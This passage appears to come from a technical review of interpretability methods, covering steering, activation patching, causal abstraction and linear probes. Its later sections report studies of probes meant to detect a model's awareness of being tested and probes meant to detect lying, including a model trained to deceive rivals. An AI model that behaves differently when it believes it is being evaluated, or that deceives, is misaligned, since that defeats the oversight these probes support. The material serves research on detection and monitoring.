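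Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, so an effect means little without a comparison. The usual control for steering is a set of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and token positions. If the chosen vector changes 40 percent of answers and the random ones change 35 percent, the experimenter has learned very little about the chosen vector.

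Matching controls on length alone may be too lenient, because a network can be insensitive to most random directions but sensitive to many directions in an SAE's dictionary. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) therefore uses controls drawn at random from other features in the same SAE whose expected effect size falls in a middle range. This prevents a feature from looking well behaved merely because it does very little.

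Duan also measures specificity, the size of the intended effect relative to the side effects. The study adds each feature's direction at a fixed dose, counts how many features in a later layer's SAE move by more than 0.05, and divides this count by the size of the change in the model's output. A second measure is the cosine similarity between the change in output on each prompt and the average change over all prompts. It is near 1 when a direction pushes the output the same way on every prompt, and much lower when it pushes the output in unrelated ways, even if its average effect is large. A single label is unlikely to describe a low-scoring direction well.

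The output also has to remain coherent. If a model repeats "coffee" until it runs out of space, it has mentioned the topic, but this is poor evidence that the experimenter found its concept of coffee. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models toward ten topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts. They checked whether the text mentioned the topic and had another language model rate its grammar, consistency and relevance. Successful steering often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. The comparison with prompting matters when choosing a way to control a model, but it doesn't count against the causal claim, since a direction can influence the output even if there are easier ways to get the same result.

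Experimenters should report results at several intervention strengths, because an effect that grows steadily from small interventions is better evidence than one that appears only after a very large one. The multiplier α can't be used to compare strength across methods, because the directions it multiplies differ. Bhalla and colleagues instead compare methods at equal distances between the original and edited activations.

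Any direction found by training needs to be tested on new data. Makelov and colleagues tested theirs on sentences whose names, objects, places and wording differed from those in the training data. When they trained DAS on only a few names, it overfitted.

The experimenter should write down the expected direction of the change before making the edit. Nearly every edit succeeds if a rise and a fall both count as success. If only a predicted rise counts, an edit with a random effect succeeds about half the time, and ten independent predictions would all be right by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Interchange interventions are a stricter test because the experimenter also predicts which edits should leave the output unchanged.

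### When the network repairs itself

A component can produce most of the output in an ordinary run and still seem unimportant when someone removes it. Suppose an output is the sum of x, which normally equals the input u, and a backup, which is 0 when x equals u and equals u otherwise. In a normal run, x supplies the whole output. If someone sets x to 0, the backup supplies u instead, and the output doesn't change.

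McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They ran 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's chosen answer, with all other layers held at their normal values. The total effect is the change in that score when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

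Later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 10 points to the answer's score would appear to add only 3 in an ablation study. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

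The finding makes "with the rest held fixed" ambiguous for components inside a network. Freezing the later layers gives the direct effect but ignores any influence the component has through them. Letting them respond includes that influence, but also the repair. It is best to measure both, to ablate a component together with its suspected backups, and to treat a weak ablation result as inconclusive. Ablation is still informative because the repair was incomplete.

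This kind of counteraction also seems to occur without damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the activation during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern. Much patching research relies on GPT-2, so results from it may not carry over to other models in this respect.

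To test whether one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often added to the missing direction instead of opposing it, most strongly in early layers. They caution that the extreme settings put the model in states it never normally reaches, and that this reversal may have a separate cause.

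A weak response to a small intervention doesn't refute a causal claim if later layers cancel part of the intervention's effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such cancellation could be why earlier researchers needed to steer with up to ten times a feature's highest observed value, though they didn't test the suggestion directly. Larger interventions would overcome the cancellation, but they are also the most likely to produce artifacts.

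### A patch that wakes an unused pathway

Patching can also make a component look like a cause when it isn't one in ordinary runs. Researchers often want to patch a single direction v, leaving the rest of the activation alone. To patch from run A into run B, they compute

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

For example, a component might have two coordinates, x1 and x2. The value of x1 carries the feature and is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for the other. Later parts of the network use only x2, which is always 0. The activation is therefore (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B.

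Now suppose we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The activation's component along v is 1/√2 in run A and −1/√2 in run B, so the difference is √2. Multiplying v by this difference gives (1, 1), and adding that to run B's activation, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The part of the network that reads x2 now gets a 1, and the output changes.

| What the experimenter patches into run B | Activation after the patch | Value that later layers read |
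|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 alone | (−1, 0), the same as before | 0 |
| the whole component | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal direction turns part of a difference that exists only in x1 into a change along x2. An experimenter who saw only the last row would conclude that the direction carries the feature to the output, even though patching the whole component, which includes that direction, has no effect.

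Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. They used pairs of sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a drink. The sentences in each pair differ only in the order of the opening names, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". The model answers "Mary", partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Patching that position information from one sentence into the other should make it answer "John". They used DAS to train one direction inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the full activation after that layer, where the MLP's output is added to the outputs of earlier layers.

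| Patch | Preference for the right name removed, MLP | Answers flipped, MLP | Preference removed, full activation | Answers flipped, full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 47% | 4% | 141% | 75% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 14% | 0% | 128% | 63% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |

A figure above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. No part of the full activation is strictly unread, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three most relevant attention heads ignore. The direction in the full activation survived both checks. The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when they removed its unread part, and patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

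MLPs have many directions in which such effects can arise. This one holds 3,072 numbers and writes its output into 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions don't affect anything later in the model. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which shows that the patch's success didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

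Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that removing the unread part is a bad test. They use Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the third direction also has an unread part, because raising the third value by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part cuts the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so a direction that both groups consider genuine fails the test.

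They also question the size of the effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name gets the rest, it removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. They think that flipping 4 percent of answers means DAS found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't flip answers on its own, because several components contribute to the answer, and three effects of this size would be enough to flip it.

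The objection to the unread-part test seems right, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, where rotating the coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions. But the objection doesn't refute the result for the whole MLP. A defender of the MLP direction could say that the MLP contains two representations of name position whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their evidence suggests that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network would have to contain such a pair.

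Both groups agree about the full activation, where Wu and colleagues reproduced the result, with 70 percent of swaps giving the predicted answer. The MLP direction is best described as able to influence the answer, but there is no evidence that it normally carries the names' positions. A stronger claim would require patching the whole component too.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model holds a fact. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations at one place in the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery shows that restoring those activations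 is enough to bring the answer back when the rest of the run is damaged.

On average, tracing pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this result to choose where to apply ROME, a method that replaces a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. ROME worked well, and many readers could reasonably take this as confirmation that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

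In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

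ROME's success rate probably contributed to these figures, because it averaged above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than about 3 additional percentage points of the variation. It explained the most when they made the editing task resemble tracing by adding the same noise to the prompt.

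They conclude that tracing identifies where a representation carries the fact during a run, while editing identifies where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Makelov and colleagues later explained part of the mechanism by showing that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction in the MLP, and that the intervention lost almost all its effect when they removed the direction's unread part. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer in an MLP that never held the fact. A successful edit isn't good evidence that an experimenter has found the original route, and a poor match between tracing and editing results doesn't show that tracing was wrong about where the information was.

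### Algorithms that fit any network

Interchange interventions need an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. DAS uses a rotation, which is linear. The formal theory of causal abstraction, which defines when an algorithm counts as a description of a network, doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

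They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer's activations preserve all the information in the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
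5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why this works. Because the activation still contains the whole input, the map can recover the input and compute any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads the network to the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore runs the algorithm, and the network only passes along the result.

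Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, because a proof that one exists doesn't show that it can be learned from limited data. On the sentences about two people, flexible nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on test data for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the equality task, they exceeded 80 percent for a random network. But for an algorithm that copies x1 before working out everything else, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough.

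Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy on a language model with 410 million parameters only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability to do the task. On the equality task, the equalities seemed to become harder to find in the third layer with linear maps, but not with nonlinear ones. An experimenter's conclusion about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on the kind of map used.

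Interchange interventions can still be useful. A test with linear maps fails on random networks, so passing it is informative. But the test assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, which isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and they note that researchers never settled the same question for probes. The most sensible practice is probably to report accuracy for maps of increasing flexibility and to repeat the search on randomized copies of the network, a control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more generally.

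### Activations that the model never produces

In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation (0, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this is common in practice. The study compared natural activations with those produced by patching along the average difference between two groups of prompts, by editing through an SAE, and by DAS. It measured how far one cloud of activations would have to move to match the other, and used the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods, including simple patches along one direction, even though such patches often produce exactly the behavior that the experimenter expects.

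An unusual activation is harmless if it differs from normal ones only in directions that no later part of the model uses, because the difference can't affect the output. Bhalla and colleagues argue that even edits outside the normal range may be legitimate, because each layer adds its contribution to a running total and models seem to represent many concepts as directions in that total. But such an edit may also set off a process that plays no part in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues checked for this by measuring an intermediate step, the MLP's output, along the direction that later attention heads use. The output barely differed between the two kinds of sentence before their patch, but differed strongly afterwards.

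Experimenters can reduce the risk by making smaller edits, replacing activations with real ones recorded on other prompts instead of zeros, and reporting how far the edited activations lie from natural ones. Real activations can still create an unnatural combination, because a layer's activation from one prompt may never occur alongside the other layers' activations from another. Staying within the normal range would also rule out some informative experiments. If two quantities always rise and fall together, changing only one could reveal which is the cause, but it necessarily puts the model in a state it has never been in.

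### Claims and the tests that could refute them

| Claim | Test that could refute it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This feature of the prompt affects the answer | Edit the feature and compare with neutral edits of the same size | Answers change no more often than after neutral edits |
| The behavior depends on this component | Ablate it with values from other prompts, alone and with suspected backups | The behavior survives both ablations |
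| This activation is enough to produce the behavior | Patch it into runs that lack the behavior | The behavior doesn't appear |
| This direction can influence the behavior | Steer at several doses and compare with matched random directions | Random directions do as well, or only incoherent text results |
| This direction carries the feature in ordinary runs | Patch the direction and then the whole component, on new prompts | The direction has an effect but the whole component has none |
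| The effect is specific to this behavior | Measure unrelated outputs at the same dose | Side effects are as large as the intended effect |
| The network follows this algorithm | Make interchange interventions with a restricted map, on new inputs and on randomized networks | Outputs differ from the predictions, or randomized networks score as well |
| This is the best place to edit the behavior | Make the same edit in several places | Edits elsewhere work as well or better |

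## Linear probes: information that can be read and information the model uses

A linear probe labels an activation h as having a property P when w·h exceeds a threshold b. Researchers usually find the weights w by logistic regression, or by subtracting the average activation without P from the average activation with it. They report the probe's accuracy or its AUROC, the probability that a random example with P gets a higher score w·h than a random example without P. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

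Inferring from a high score that the model uses P can go wrong in two ways. The probe may read a correlate of P instead of P itself, which is a wrong-property error. Or it may read P correctly from information that has no influence on the model's behavior, which is an unused-property error.

Exposing a wrong-property error requires only the probe's scores on prompts where P occurs without its likely correlates, or they occur without P. To expose an unused-property error, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. Each test can miss the other error. Suppose a probe for dangerous requests really detects rude words, and rude words make the model refuse. Ablating the probe's direction will then reduce refusals, even though the probe doesn't detect danger.

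### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Both problems came up first in linguistics, where researchers had trained probes to read parts of speech and sentence structure from language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether such a probe finds grammar in the activations or learns it from its training labels. They built a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags. The model can't have learned these tags, so the probe can only succeed by memorizing which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

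A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, correctly predicted 97.2 percent of real parts of speech and 71.2 percent of random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real task but 92.8 percent on the random one, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

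A selective probe may still read something that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method of the same name, which removes the property from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), they fitted a probe, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They applied INLP to the activations from which BERT predicts words and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly.

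| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

Phrase starts were easy to decode, but BERT did just as well without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six cases are too few to establish much. The last row is hard to interpret because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins it. The phrase result also depends on whether BERT's input includes the word it is predicting, as it did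 in this experiment. When the word was hidden, as it is in training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing random directions lowered it by 0.3.

The method works only if the experimenter removes P and nothing else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that INLP also makes random changes to activations, and that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, are more targeted.

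Many experimenters instead remove too little, because they ablate only the one direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with an activation that stores a yes-or-no property y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy and the experimenter deletes it, the activation becomes (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it relied on the first copy and stays the same if it relied on the second. In both cases y was still available, so the experiment didn't test whether the model needs it.

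Jiang checked for this by fitting a new probe after each ablation, on models that track simple quantities such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. In one pretrained model, ablating a single direction lowered task accuracy by only 0.02 percent, but using INLP to erase everything that a linear probe could read removed almost all of the model's accuracy. The first result alone would have suggested a clear unused-property error. In the two pretrained models, erasure with INLP lowered task accuracy by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, compared with under 3 percent for erasing random subspaces of the same size. A null result from ablating one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a property. Fitting one more probe takes little compute and shows whether the ablation worked, though even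 INLP may leave behind information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

### Probes for test awareness that detected formatting

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Several groups have therefore trained probes to distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, typically by contrasting benchmark questions with chat messages. These two kinds of text also look different, since benchmark questions often have a fixed layout with lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format with a two-by-two design:

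- **Tests in benchmark format** came from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic.
- **Tests in casual format** were the opening turns of conversations in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue.
- **Requests in casual format** were real users' first messages to a chatbot.
- **Requests in benchmark format** were the same kind of user message, which another language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems without any mention of a test.

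The standard probe was trained on only the first and third groups, as in earlier work, with 1,076 length-matched prompts in each. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Requests, casual format | Requests, benchmark format |
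|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's results matched the format almost perfectly, with 94.5 percent of the reformatted requests flagged and none of the casual tests. Devbunova also had user messages rewritten in an academic tone but without a benchmark layout. The probe flagged almost none of these, so it wasn't responding to formal language. Some of the reformatted questions had originally included an answer by mistake, and removing these answers raised the share flagged from 55–70 percent to about 94 percent.

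This is a clear wrong-property error. An ordinary test set, in which purpose and format agree, would have hidden it. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognize a prompt's purpose. But that probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned what MuTual conversations look like instead. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are only proxies and that the study covers one model and only linear probes, and doesn't claim that models are unaware of being tested. The study didn't measure the model's behavior, so it doesn't show whether the model uses either property.

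The wording of the training prompts causes a similar problem. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to announce ordinary use, and wrapped identical tasks in all 36 combinations. Each combination gave a probe direction, which Noël tested on the same 400 items. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more or less aware of being tested, and Noël could get either result by changing the wording. Changing only the ordinary-use wording, with one evaluation wording held fixed, moved the correlation between model size and probe score from 0.94 to −0.82. These correlations come from only four models, but the slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items.

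Differences between models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. Averaging over many wordings would improve a comparison between models a lot, while adding test items would hardly help. Noël also found that surface form alone largely separates the two classes in the test set, so a direction with no information about evaluation can reproduce a substantial part of the published scores.

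### Why accuracy can't reveal a wrong-property error

A probe can rank every example correctly and still respond to something irrelevant. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two attributes that are each 0 or 1, a target T and a nuisance N. One probe's score is T. The other's is T + ½N, which is at least 1 whenever T is 1 and at most ½ whenever T is 0. Both probes have an AUROC of 1, but only the second probe's score changes when N changes and T stays the same.

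Klein measured such changes in real probes by editing the text. One set of probes was trained to detect a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, which matched the reviewer's opinion of the food in 90 percent of the training examples. Klein then changed only what the reviews said about the food. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent accuracy, these edits moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service. In a second setting, probes distinguished surgeons from nurses almost perfectly, but changing only the person's gender moved their scores by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between the two occupations. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect.

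Most of the systematic effect disappeared when Klein balanced the training data so that the nuisance no longer predicted the target. Two language models judged whether each edit had changed only the nuisance. They accepted just 41 percent of the restaurant edits, and the accepted edits may not be typical of the rest, which adds some uncertainty.

### Truth probes trained only on honest answers

Balancing the data requires examples in which the two attributes differ, and sometimes the training set has none. A developer who wants to detect lies might train a truth probe on prompts where the model has no reason to lie, then apply it to prompts where the model does. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why a below-chance score on the second set doesn't imply that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

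In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

| User | True bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
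| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the truth and expected-answer columns are identical, so training a probe on either gives the same weights. On rival trials the columns are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth is a, its AUROC for the expected answer is 1 − a. We can't tell from the ally trials which of the two will be high. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

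Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. Over three training runs, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for the truth of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, so they tracked the expected answer almost perfectly. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the truth was still readable. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the truth from the expected answer, because the second set of probes learned from about twice as many examples, including labeled lies.

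Training on allies alone doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The wording of the training prompts can also determine whether a probe reverses. For one set of instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under those instructions with one trained under different instructions. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

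The secret bit appears in the prompt, so the better probes may have just read a copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trials stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain as copying. However, no model lied reliably in this version. The remedy also needs labeled examples of lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the failures of other published lie detectors.

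The direction that was better for reading the truth was worse for steering. Jayabahu steered a Gemma model that had been instructed to lie to rivals, at layer 32, and counted truthful answers on rival trials where the bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 37 to 52 percent when steering along the direction trained on both ally and rival trials, and from 16 to 93 percent with the direction trained only on ally trials. Steering adds the same vector on every trial, so the larger effect may only be a general push towards answering "1".

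### Features that a truth probe reads and features that move the answer

A probe's direction can affect behavior even though the parts of it that look most important do very little. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this when they split a truth probe into SAE features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to judge as True or False, with instructions to answer incorrectly. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Its score is approximately a sum over SAE features:

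w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how strongly the probe would respond to the feature. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for answering "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's activity. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features that the probe weighted heavily weren't among those to which the output was most sensitive.

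They then ablated sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Ablating 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13 percent of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27 percent. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 percent, and ablating random features changed about 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" throughout. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's score much more than ablating the shared features did, but it changed fewer answers.

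The shared features had an advantage because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly by their estimated influence on the same output. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12 percent versus 8.5 percent, and random features stayed at 1 percent.

Out of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, and 4 changed the other way. The shared features normally add to the model's preference for "True", so removing them lowers that preference for true and false statements alike, and the answer changes wherever the preference was weak. The model didn't become more honest, since its accuracy under the instruction to answer incorrectly fell from 40 percent to 33 percent. The raw counts exaggerate the imbalance because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only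 90 times. About 12 percent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones.

The probe's direction still matters to the model, since ablating the whole direction changed 18 percent of answers. The mistake is to judge a feature's importance by the probe's weights, because a feature with a large w·dᵢ has little effect if it is hardly ever active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contributions to the probe's score, which take activity into account, ablating them changed 17.6 percent of answers. Ablating the 16 features with the largest weights changed 6.1 percent, and ablating the 16 with the largest gradients changed 5.4 percent. Probes can therefore help to find features that matter, at least in the one model, layer and task where Tiwari and colleagues ran most of their tests.

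### Correct information that doesn't reach the answer

Unused-property errors are easiest to see when a model answers wrongly but a probe reads the right answer from the same activation. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight language models yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained the probes only on questions whose answers agree with common sense. On 80 questions whose answers contradict it, the probes recovered the answer the prompt supported at least 96.9 percent of the time for every model, while the models gave that answer between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did much worse, so memorization doesn't seem to explain the result.

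Ding and Zhang also tested whether the information affects the model's outputs. They took pairs of common-sense questions that differ only in which event is the cause, and found the direction along which Qwen2.5-7B's activations differed. Removing this direction eliminated 96 percent of the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. So the model uses this direction on common-sense questions. But on questions that contradict common sense, altering the activation's value along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

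Replacing the entire activation at the last token with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers. Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the full activation can change the model's answer even though the single direction can't. But they made the replacement at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so they may mostly have copied over an answer the model had already reached on the other question. The gap between what the probes read and what the model answers is well supported, but these experiments don't show where the correct information gets lost.

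### Probe directions that passed intervention tests

Some probes have passed demanding causal tests. The best-known example involves the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a grid and flip discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. It learned to suggest legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent, without being given the rules or shown a board. To find out whether it kept track of the board internally, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, only a little better than probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time.

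To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped. They checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the edited board. This test is much stricter than checking only whether the output changes, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should appear and disappear.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property, the color of each disc. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Black is the current player's color on one move and the opponent's on the next, so no single direction can represent "black" throughout a game. Linear probes for "mine, yours or empty"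 were more than 99 percent accurate in the later layers, compared with about 75 percent for "black, white or empty".

Nanda and colleagues then steered the model along these directions on 1,000 test positions and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it failed to predict.

| Edit to the board | Average errors without steering | Average errors with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
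| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The model's moves were therefore almost exactly right for the edited board. This is strong evidence that the probes label the directions correctly and that the model uses them. The model may still not always work out the board before the legal moves, because late in the game it often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Steering still worked there, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way to find legal moves.

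Ordinary language models also provide supporting evidence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) combined probes with causal experiments and concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction. They found that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements identified this direction better than other linear probes did. This conclusion fits the finding by Tiwari and colleagues that removing a truth direction changed 18 percent of answers. But the choice of statements matters here too. Jayabahu points to a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues, who found that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with whether a statement contains a negation. They separated the two by adding negated statements to the training data.

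Results can also differ between models and subjects. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that represent membership in a category, such as being part of France. They tested these directions by giving a model the words "Paris is part of", subtracting the direction for France, adding the one for Germany, and checking whether "Germany" became more likely than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits worked 56 percent of the time, averaged over five subjects, compared with 0.14 percent for random directions of the same length. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the right category for 80 percent of organisms, but only 12 percent of the edits worked.

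A low success rate may result from a poor choice of direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, directions from a standard linear classifier worked 35 percent of the time. Sakata and colleagues reached 56 percent by modeling how the network gets from a member to its category. Someone who had tried only the standard classifier would have underestimated how much the model's answers depend on this information.

### When readable information starts to affect behavior

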